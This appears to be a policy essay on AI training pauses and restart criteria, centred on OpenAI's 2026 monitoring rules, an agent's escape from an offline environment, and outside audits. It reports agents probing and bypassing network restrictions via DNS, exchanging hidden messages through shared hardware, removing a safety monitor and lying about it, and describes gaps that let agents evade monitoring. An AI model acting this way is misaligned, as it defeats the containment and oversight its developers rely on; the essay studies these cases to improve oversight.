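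On September 1, OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical and, in the same announcement, concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen that test's material in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI began releasing the model on September 3, initially limiting its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

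OpenAI restarted its largest run four days before it formally decided that the model was Critical. A defender of the company can say that the label no longer mattered, because OpenAI had applied its strictest controls to Astra since August 7. Applying them early was more cautious than waiting for proof, and a company that held back its riskiest work during the three weeks it took to confirm a finding would deserve credit.

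The order of events is a serious problem for the halt clause, however. If the clause applied from August 7, OpenAI let some development continue. If it applied only from September 1, it never stopped any development, because the company had already declared the safeguards adequate. A developer that controls the date of its own designation can delay it until its preparations are finished, much as a drug sponsor can delay its own finding of unreasonable risk. A better clause, like the repair deadlines at nuclear plants, would start the halt when the developer first cannot rule out the dangerous capability.

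The standard for release was no easier to check. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59 percent for Sol. The remaining 8.5 percent is well above the 1 percent that Stelling and colleagues suggested as a possible limit for successful jailbreaks. The comparison is rough because OpenAI has other defences, such as classifiers that block harmful requests, for attempts the model doesn't refuse. But the Preparedness Framework doesn't specify what failure rate would have been too high for these defences and the model's refusals combined.

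### Thirty minutes to show a false alarm

The most checkable rule to come out of the summer is OpenAI's procedure for monitoring its models. OpenAI now runs small detectors on a model's internal activity each time it produces a token, or fragment of text. The detectors pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning, its tool use and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity.

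If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends a top-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to determine conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

The important choice here is what happens to alerts that staff can't resolve in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gets 100 such alerts, of which 10 are genuine. Within half an hour its staff confirm 4 of the genuine ones and correctly dismiss 60 of the false ones. They are still unsure about the other 36, of which 6 are genuine and 30 false. The burden of proof then decides the outcome:

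| Rule | Genuine violations stopped | Genuine violations left running | Unnecessary pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause only if staff confirm the violation | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Pause unless staff show the alert is false | 10 | 0 | 30 |

In the earlier symbols, the second rule adds 30F in false alarms and removes 6M in missed stops, so it is better whenever a missed stop is more than five times as bad as an unnecessary pause. F is likely to be small here, because staff can resume the work as soon as they establish that the alert was false.

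The second rule is also easier to audit. When staff must confirm a violation before pausing, they can investigate slowly or reluctantly without ever breaking the rule. The second rule requires them to pause unless they clear the alert, so an auditor needs only the time of the alert, the time and grounds of any decision that it was false, and the time the work stopped. If an alert came at 2:00, nobody had cleared it by 2:30 and the run was still going at 3:00, the company broke its rule, even if the alert later proved false.

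After Salem, the NRC made the plant's operators learn to trip the reactor first and diagnose the fault afterwards. OpenAI's procedure is similar but slower. If the alert takes the full 30 minutes and the review takes another 30, a model can continue for an hour after the monitors first detect a problem, which is as long as the long-horizon model took to get out of an isolated environment.

OpenAI retains a good deal of discretion, most of it before the clock starts. It decides how sensitive the detectors are, which boundaries are critical and what makes a violation "likely". It could halve the number of pauses by adjusting a detector, and an auditor who saw only the alerts would still find perfect compliance. Auditors would also need to see changes to the detectors and a sample of cases that produced no alert. They could plant simulated violations to measure how many the system catches.

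The review also involves discretion. The research team helps decide whether an alert is false, though it may want its run to continue. "Conclusively" has no stated standard of evidence. "Expected to pause" is weaker than an automatic cut-off, although Forlini reports that the procedures call for an immediate pause. OpenAI hasn't published a condition for restarting after a pause, or a rule for when the monitoring system stops working. A model that hides its intentions from the monitors won't trigger the alert that starts the review period.

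The procedure covers all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. From August 7, OpenAI required the same monitoring for every use of Astra with tools. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company later extended monitoring to all internal deployments of frontier models that use tools. The earlier system had covered only the work that OpenAI considered riskiest.

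OpenAI estimates that monitoring requires compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored, though this varies a great deal between workloads. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes this as an addition, so 100 units of monitored computing would need about 20 more for the monitors. Unlike the losses from a pause, this demand is continuous, whether or not an alert sounds. A company short of computing power will be tempted to monitor fewer workloads, which would also reduce the number of pauses. An outside check on the 30-minute rule would therefore have to cover the list of monitored workloads as well as the response to each alert.

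## OpenAI's pause of September 2026 and its restart

On September 20, 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the company's internet restrictions, a few weeks after OpenAI announced its 30-minute rule for alerts. OpenAI paused much of its frontier work and resumed it on October 1. No AI developer has documented a restart in more detail, so the episode is a good test of restart criteria when the same company sets them and decides whether it has met them.

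### An alert and a slow stop

According to OpenAI's incident report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the agent's training task was to identify the author of a blog post from biographical clues. It was supposed to work offline, using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, the agent guessed that the task came from a public benchmark and looked for the answer in the benchmark's data. It then began testing its network access. OpenAI's systems blocked a direct attempt to contact a public chatbot, but they had a gap in their filtering of DNS, the service computers use to look up internet addresses. The agent used this gap to ask the chatbot for the capital of France, got the right answer and sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and in the other four the agent asked for ways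 to reach more of the internet.

Some syndicated reports date the incident to September 2, but OpenAI's post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), gives September 20.

The agent did little harm, but its actions disproved part of OpenAI's safety case. The company had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did produce an alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and staff were confused about whether it was supposed to. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

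The 30-minute rule covers only likely violations of a critical security boundary, but an agent reaching the internet from an offline environment should count as one. If so, OpenAI missed its deadline by about two hours. As at OpenAI, the automatic shutdown at the Salem nuclear plant failed and people had to intervene, but the Salem operators shut the reactor down manually in less than a minute.

### What stopped, and for how long

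After stopping the affected run, OpenAI decided to pause all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. It isn't clear whether "with tool-use" applies to all three activities or only to inference. Business Standard reported that OpenAI had paused all training of these models. Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) described a pause in training that involves tools, which would have let pre-training continue. Exame added that OpenAI hadn't specified which other models were affected, or whether the pause covered only tools that give access to the internet. When OpenAI later described the restart, it mentioned RL training and internal inference, which suggests but doesn't prove that pre-training never stopped.

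The length of the pause is also uncertain. OpenAI says it lasted 11 days, counting from September 20. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the decision to halt came hours after a disclosure on Friday, September 25. That disclosure concerned other incidents, in which OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites over the summer. If the wider pause began that Friday, it lasted six days, and OpenAI had stopped only the affected run for the five days before that. An auditor could settle the question with a log of when each workload stopped and started.

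### The conditions OpenAI announced

During the pause, OpenAI said it would not resume until it had "validated that the gap is resolved" and "performed additional red-teaming of the system" (attacking it to find weaknesses). In a statement that Condon quotes, the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

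The condition about the gap is good because it specifies a particular fault, and another engineer could check the repair by trying the same route again. But it covers only one way out of the environment. The red-teaming condition is broader, but it requires only that OpenAI run tests, so the company could have met it and restarted even if the tests had found ten open routes to the internet. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept its promise to be confident, and none of these statements named anyone outside the company whom OpenAI had to convince.

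Sydney von Arx, founder of the AI safety organisation Nightingale, asked in Exame whether OpenAI would patch the problem and resume as fast as possible, or find the root cause and fix it. OpenAI found the cause of the leak but explained the agent's behaviour less clearly. Anthropic had suspected that badly designed tasks taught its models to cheat, but OpenAI reported that the reward signal in this run already penalised what the agent did. OpenAI then abandoned the model and said it would not resume training it.

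OpenAI relied on a replacement rather than a full explanation, as happened at Davis-Besse. There, however, the NRC also made the plant's owner correct the inspection and management failures that led to the damage. If something in OpenAI's training methods produced the agent's behaviour, a new model trained by the same methods may repeat it.

### Attacks and repairs

The September agent escaped from an "offline world" of stored web pages that OpenAI had built over the previous months. Several headlines in October wrongly presented offline training as the company's response to the escape. During the pause, OpenAI attacked the offline environment and repaired the weaknesses it found.

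OpenAI assembled teams of agents, powered by the models with the strongest cyber abilities, and told them to look for ways out of their isolated environments. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by ANI, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its own services. These weaknesses let agents escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. Agents that were supposed to be separated also found a way to exchange messages through shared hardware.

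OpenAI patched software, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. To address the hidden messages, it added checks for models trying to collaborate, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company also reported flaws to the software's maintainers, which made some other companies' systems safer as well. One flaw was in a widely used data-compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that the tool's source code had contained a fix since February, but no new version came out until OpenAI reported the danger.

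The testing agents used tools and ran on very capable models, which is the kind of work OpenAI had just paused. Its conditions for restarting implied an exception for safety tests, and any pause rule needs one. But the exception is dangerous because the tests opened new routes to the live internet, and an agent's use of such a route had caused the pause. A rule that exempts restart tests should require closer supervision of them than of ordinary training.

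The shutdown system warranted a separate test because its failure had let a detected escape last for hours. Before Salem could restart, its owner had to test the new breaker parts repeatedly. The equivalent for OpenAI would be to plant simulated violations in training runs and measure how long each run takes to stop. ANI reports that OpenAI improved the system, but gives no stopping times.

### What "trivially" rules out

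The main evidence OpenAI offered for its defences was that its tests had found no way onto the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from the monitoring system. In its post on X the same day, it wrote "easily" instead of "trivially".

This result rules out only a route that is both easy to use and hidden from the monitors. It leaves open the possibility of a route that takes skill and leaves no trace, or an easy one that sets off an alert. The September gap itself was not a hidden route, because the monitors detected the agent that used it. A system that still had that gap could therefore have produced the same result. (OpenAI says it closed the gap, and it added blocking controls at two independent layers.)

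Whether OpenAI's system passed depends on how the standard is worded. It failed if the standard is that agents can't reach the internet, because agents found several weaknesses that let them do so, but it passed if the standard is that they can't do so trivially and in secret. Neither "trivially" nor "easily" was in the conditions that OpenAI announced in September. The company may have defined the standard precisely for its own staff before the tests began, but the public first saw it on October 23, after OpenAI had run the tests, judged the results and restarted. This timing left OpenAI free to fit the standard to the results, as an investigator in Pocock's lymphoma trial would have been if they had picked a boundary after seeing the data.

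In OpenAI's defence, tests like these exist to find flaws, and a developer that reports many of them may have looked harder than its rivals. It would also be unreasonable to demand proof that no route exists. The NRC let Davis-Besse restart on "reasonable assurance", which is hardly more precise than "trivially". But the NRC itself judged whether it had that assurance, and it rejected the plant operator's first claim to be ready.

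A stricter bar could still have been practical. OpenAI could have announced in September that it would restart once 1,000 agents, each with 48 hours and a fixed computing budget, had failed to contact an outside server without setting off an alert within five minutes. It would also have needed to repeat the test with new agents after the last repair, because each repair changes the system. (The numbers are invented, but any numbers published in advance would have prevented the argument over wording.)

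OpenAI has since adopted a more ambitious aim. It now says it must "always be able to prevent" a frontier model from gaining "unauthorized, arbitrary access to the live internet", according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*. The word "arbitrary" is also open to dispute. The September agent could exchange questions and answers with a chatbot but had not managed to open websites, so OpenAI could argue that the escape didn't breach the new standard.

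### Containment without evidence about behaviour

OpenAI announced the restart in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Its public statements give evidence of how hard it is for a model to escape that environment, but no evidence of how often a model in training will try to escape.

There is a reasonable case for concentrating on containment. OpenAI points out that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training, so the company relies more on isolation and monitoring at this stage. An environment that can hold agents trying as hard as they can to escape can also hold a model that tries only occasionally.

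However, containment tests can always miss an escape route, and the remaining risk then depends on how often the model tries to escape, which these tests don't measure. Suppose that each serious attempt has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a hidden route. A red team of 1,000 agents making one attempt each would find nothing about 90 percent of the time (0.9999^1,000), and the company would probably restart. It then trains a model on a million tasks. If the model tries to escape in 1 percent of them, it makes 10,000 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent. If it tries in 0.01 percent of them, it makes 100 attempts, and the chance is 1 percent.

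OpenAI could already estimate how often a model tries, because it had compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in an experiment with planted targets. If it had run the same experiment on each model due to resume training, and announced the highest acceptable rate beforehand, the restart would have had a criterion for behaviour as well as one for containment.

A model's behaviour can also weaken containment directly. On October 21, news outlets reported that an agent running on Astra had removed a safety monitor during coding work inside OpenAI and then lied about it. The evidence for the restart depends on monitoring what agents do, so it is less reliable if agents can interfere with the monitors.

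### What the outside reviewers had examined

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published a review of OpenAI's monitoring on October 22, the day before OpenAI disclosed the restart. The reviewers worked between July 21 and August 11 and assessed the monitoring system as it existed on or before July 21, so their review was not an outside check on the decision to restart. OpenAI was already expanding the system while they worked.

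Each organisation sent one researcher. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The researchers worked on company devices that never left the building, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site. They wanted to know how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could disable or evade the monitoring.

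METR found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their recent actions from being monitored, and two settings that could switch monitoring off for new agents. It also found that OpenAI's coding agents could, in principle, get around their security restrictions and do anything the person running them was allowed to do. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports METR's estimate that only 75 to 94 percent of the relevant internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring.

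By that estimate, 6% to 25% of traffic was outside the system. An unmonitored agent can use an open route without concealing anything, so a claim about what agents can do "while concealing their activity" needs a figure for monitoring coverage. OpenAI has extended its monitoring since July, and coverage in October may be much better, but METR and Redwood haven't measured it. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they haven't verified the fixes.

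The public also knows much less than OpenAI about what the reviewers found. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the reviewers agreed to publish only a broad summary, and OpenAI could remove sensitive information from it. Unlike in some of their earlier evaluations, the reviewers couldn't independently disclose anything OpenAI removed. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that the reviewers never intended the pilot to provide full public transparency and that they expect future reviews to be more open.

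A similar review would have been hard to fit into the September pause. The pilot took three weeks and its summary appeared ten weeks after the work ended, while the whole pause lasted 11 days by OpenAI's longer count. For an outside check to influence a restart, evaluators need to know the systems already when the pause begins and be allowed to publish a short verdict before training resumes. On November 2, a month after the restart, OpenAI announced that outside researchers from the security firm Cathedral would help attack its defences in its next round of testing.

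### Three weeks before the public knew

OpenAI resumed training on October 1 but did not disclose this until October 23. For those 22 days, anyone relying on its last announcement would have thought the pause was still in force. Outsiders had no chance to question the evidence before OpenAI acted on it. OpenAI could have disclosed the restart date while withholding technical details of the flaws its agents had found. Software maintainers may have needed time to fix those flaws, and describing them earlier could have helped attackers. When the NRC approved the restart of Davis-Besse, it published its reasons item by item.

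OpenAI was also still reviewing its models' past activity when it disclosed the restart. Since July it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. OpenAI could reasonably continue this review after the restart, much as the NRC let Salem postpone a long breaker test. But a published list would have shown outsiders which tasks OpenAI had to finish before restarting and which could wait.

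Under the one restriction that remains, OpenAI will keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget notes that OpenAI hasn't described the improvements it would require. Its commitment to make intensive red-teaming part of the safety cases for future training could produce a more definite standard.

### The release of GPT-6.1 Astra

While training was paused, OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 28). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

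This decision was based on the model's behaviour, whereas the evidence for resuming training was about containment. The difference makes sense because a released model works on customers' computers and the open internet, where OpenAI can't rely on an offline environment to contain it. It also means the September repairs did little to make this model fit for release.

OpenAI came closest to publishing a condition for reversing the decision on November 18, when it wrote that it delays models such as GPT-6.1 Astra if it needs "more time to meet our safety standards". Each stage of a model's development now requires a safety review before the next can begin. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI described a process for lifting the hold but did not give the score the model would have to reach.

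OpenAI presumably measured how often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority, since it would otherwise have had no basis for holding the model back. It could publish that rate, the test that produced it and the rate it would accept. Otherwise, if OpenAI trained the model further and released it as GPT-6.2, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had corrected the fault or relaxed the standard.

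## Coordinated pausing and checks by outsiders

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided alone when to stop work in 2026 and when to resume it. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), had proposed that developers stop together, so that a failed test at one company would make its competitors pause too. This would address Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise, that careless competitors would carry on. But each company would need to know that the others had really stopped.

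### One failed test, several pauses

The scheme has five steps:

1. Testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, ideally under a third party's supervision.
5. Developers resume once they reach a safety threshold.

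The developer whose model failed stops training it, postpones any scheduled runs and doesn't deploy it. It also stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to those that customers already use, and withholds research that would help others build the same ability. Competitors do the same with their own similar models. Nobody can restrict access to a model after publishing its weights, so participants would have to keep their frontier models' weights private.

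Alaga and Schuett don't define "similar". They mention architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible criteria, and a competitor about to release a product could find a difference under any of them. An auditor could avoid much of this dispute by running the failed test on every participant's models. It would have to repeat the test, since a model that passes early in training may acquire the tested ability later.

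The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who has power over the developers:

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who permits the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or third parties | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
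| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Anthropic came close to a voluntary pause in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI disclosed an escape and Anthropic responded by checking its own tests and stopping some of its work. Alaga and Schuett favour the mutual auditor as the best compromise between what would work and what companies might accept, and think the law should eventually require pauses. They would make the threshold for restarting stricter than the one for stopping, with harder and more varied tests. With the invented trigger of 8 networks out of 40, a model that took over 8 networks on Monday might take over only 7 on Tuesday by chance, and a single threshold would let work resume.

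A pause is more likely to prevent harm if competitors join it, so a lower probability of danger is enough to justify it. Suppose a developer considers a missed stop 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If competitors joining raises the chance that a pause prevents the harm from 10 percent to 50 percent, the probability of danger that justifies pausing falls from about 9 percent to about 2 percent. But when developers agree to pause together, one developer's false alarm stops them all. If ten developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year, there is about a 40 percent chance that all ten will have to stop for at least one. The auditor should therefore repeat a failed test before telling the other developers, and the developer that failed it should stay paused in the meantime.

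### Objections to stopping together

Competitors that agree to stop making a product may break competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act does much the same in the United States. Alaga and Schuett suggest that companies make their commitments independently and let an auditor pass on news of failed tests, so that competitors never discuss their plans. They say they aren't antitrust experts. Using an intermediary doesn't fully protect the companies, because authorities can still treat the arrangement as an agreement between them. A legal exemption, which Alaga and Schuett say other industries have obtained, would be safer.

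Companies also worry that auditors will leak their secrets or have them stolen. Alaga and Schuett propose that auditors examine sensitive material in rooms cut off from outside networks. This reduces the risk of theft but doesn't settle what auditors may publish, which became the main dispute in 2026.

The scheme gives developers a reason to use weak tests, since a model that passes them doesn't trigger a pause. A developer can also train a model to pass particular tests, or submit one version for testing and release another. The version of GPT-4 that outside auditors tested in 2023 differed from the one OpenAI released. Alaga and Schuett recommend secret test questions, long tests with human participants, and technical checks that the released model is the one the auditor tested. If the questions are secret, however, outsiders can't judge whether the test was any good.

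A company might also misuse a pause, either to hold competitors back if it is leading or to catch up if it has fallen behind. Alaga and Schuett argue that transparent tests and whistleblower protection would make this risky, since several teams would have to take part in the deception.

A company could also break the agreement and pay the penalty. Proposed remedies include tying penalties to revenue and having cloud providers cut off computing power to a company that should be pausing. Cutting off computing power is more promising because a cloud provider can stop a training run, while an auditor can only object to it.

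### Did the trigger fire?

Under any of the four versions, an outsider has to establish that the trigger condition was met, that the developer paused, and that it then met the restart criteria. Each finding requires different evidence.

For a trigger based on test scores, the auditor needs the full record of the evaluation: which checkpoint the developer tested and when, how many attempts the model got, which tools it had and what it did on each attempt. The auditor also needs a schedule of tests fixed in advance, because otherwise it could not tell whether the developer had skipped one. The auditor can then repeat the test on the same checkpoint with new tasks.

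A developer could follow the wording of its rule but still delay or avoid a pause by testing a checkpoint from just before a large improvement, spending months deciding what a score means, or waiting to test until training is over. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. The auditor should therefore choose the checkpoint.

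METR has come closest to checking a trigger from outside. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, it examined Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models and interviewed staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

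METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. One of Anthropic's criteria for a "highly capable" model is that automation has plausibly helped to double the rate of progress. METR's range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times, so the true figure could be well below or well above that trigger. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought the company had apparently already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

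Readers can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster. He has a point, and the secrecy would matter less if METR's finding had consequences. In Alaga and Schuett's third version, the auditor's verdict starts the pause, whereas METR could only publish an opinion, 113 days after the date of the models it concerned.

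### Did the work stop?

The software that assigns work to a company's chips logs every job, and an auditor can compare this log with the chips' total capacity. Suppose a company with 10,000 chips pauses for 14 days. Its capacity over that period is 3.36 million chip-hours. If permitted work and idle time account for 3 million, the other 360,000 are unexplained, which would be enough to keep about 1,070 chips training throughout the pause. The auditor must know about all the company's chips, including rented ones, and so also needs invoices from cloud providers.

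Electricity use is harder to falsify but reveals less about the work. If a data centre drew 100 megawatts before the pause and the paused run accounted for 30, a fall to 70 suggests that something large has stopped. But Alaga and Schuett repeat earlier advice that developers should plan other projects to fill idle computing capacity during a pause. A company that followed this advice would still draw 100 megawatts. Power readings can therefore confirm a complete shutdown, but they can't distinguish a partial pause from no pause.

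The auditor can also record a hash of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone changes the weights. If the hash is the same at the end of the pause as at the beginning, the developer hasn't secretly trained that model in the meantime. But it might have trained a copy, which it could release later under another name.

The easiest way to evade a pause is to relabel the work. A company can describe an RL run as a safety evaluation, or move its engineers to a nominally different model that the rule doesn't name. It can also keep improving its training methods on small models. Alaga and Schuett warn that such improvements could produce a sudden jump in ability when large runs resume. They suggest limiting the computing power for safety research during a pause and capping the gains in ability that research may produce.

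Inspectors can't detect a falsely labeled computing job from logs and meters, but the engineers who run it usually know what it is for. Private interviews with those engineers may be the best evidence of whether a company has kept to the purpose of a pause, if they can speak without risking their jobs.

### Was the restart earned?

The auditor first needs a copy of the restart criteria dated before the repairs began. If OpenAI had deposited one in September, outsiders could tell whether it chose the word "trivially" before or after seeing its results. The auditor then repeats the decisive tests after the last repair and before work resumes. METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's monitoring in the summer, which was too early to do this.

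A company can pass an audit honestly and still resume unsafely if the environment it tested differs from the one it uses. For example, it might test a cluster with every monitor switched on and then exempt half its training runs because monitoring is expensive. To detect this, the auditor would have to stay on after the restart, pick live jobs at random, and check that the safeguards are running on them.

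### The evaluators inside

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators with access like an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

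On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR, an outside evaluator, had begun to receive employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees can see roughly what the company's own risk assessment teams see, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

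OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. One of them, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, won't begin until early December, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The arrangements differ a great deal:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings |
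| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models covertly undermine their developer's controls | OpenAI may request redactions and must attest to information from staff unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest RL run, and monitoring | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
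| Transluce, at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest. It can report on the company's practices and publicly question redactions, so it could probably tell the public if Anthropic ignored its own pause. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is weaker. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, says that evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

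The limit on Transluce matters for pause rules because a training pause usually concerns a model that the public can't use. If Transluce found that it was unsafe to resume training such a model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the public. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. METR will have the checkpoints, training records and monitoring records of OpenAI's largest RL run, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Those records might show whether the run stopped when OpenAI said it did, though METR's agreed task is to look for misbehaviour.

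OpenAI's arrangements are weakest on staff testimony. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx of Nightingale added that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

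In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, the firings give engineers a reason to keep quiet if they know that a supposedly paused run is still going.

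Under the announced terms, the evaluators at both companies have the right to look and report, but the companies still decide when to stop and restart. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

### An accord, an annual audit and a regulator

Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September 2026. CNBC quotes the accord's request that companies "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI describes its commitment under the accord as "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An auditor could assess those controls by confirming that a pause procedure exists, without learning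 whether a particular alert should have stopped a run. A company may invite the auditor to investigate further, but the accord doesn't give the auditor a legal right to do so.

Illinois Senate Bill 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. An auditor who comes once a year will, on average, arrive about six months after a pause. By then a pause as short as OpenAI's in September would be over, so the auditor could check the paperwork but not affect the decision to restart. Even a late check would be useful if the company had to keep its job logs and test records and let the auditor compare them.

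Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses access or ignores such a demand can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

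The Commission can therefore test a model that a company has decided to resume selling, and overrule the decision if necessary. It has much less power over a decision to resume training, because the Act generally excludes research and development on a model before it reaches the market. Both companies' training pauses in 2026 mostly involved work at that stage.

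## International limits and the conditions for lifting them

European regulators can't stop a training run in California or Hangzhou. Several groups have therefore proposed a government-backed worldwide limit on AI development. Their proposals describe how a pause would start in much more detail than how it would end. Depending on the proposal, it would end on a set date, after scientists and the public reach agreement, after a technical finding, or when a treaty body decides.

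### Four ways to end a pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A fixed end date would be easy to verify, but the letter sets only a minimum length. During the pause, companies and independent experts were to write shared protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter doesn't specify what should happen if the protocols aren't ready after six months.

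In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute concedes that the wider reforms it wanted would take longer than six months. It cites a precedent from the 1970s, when biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA. The 1975 Asilomar conference ended that pause by prohibiting some experiments and setting safety rules for others.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban would have no fixed end date and should last until there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel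 laureates, had signed the statement when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported on it.

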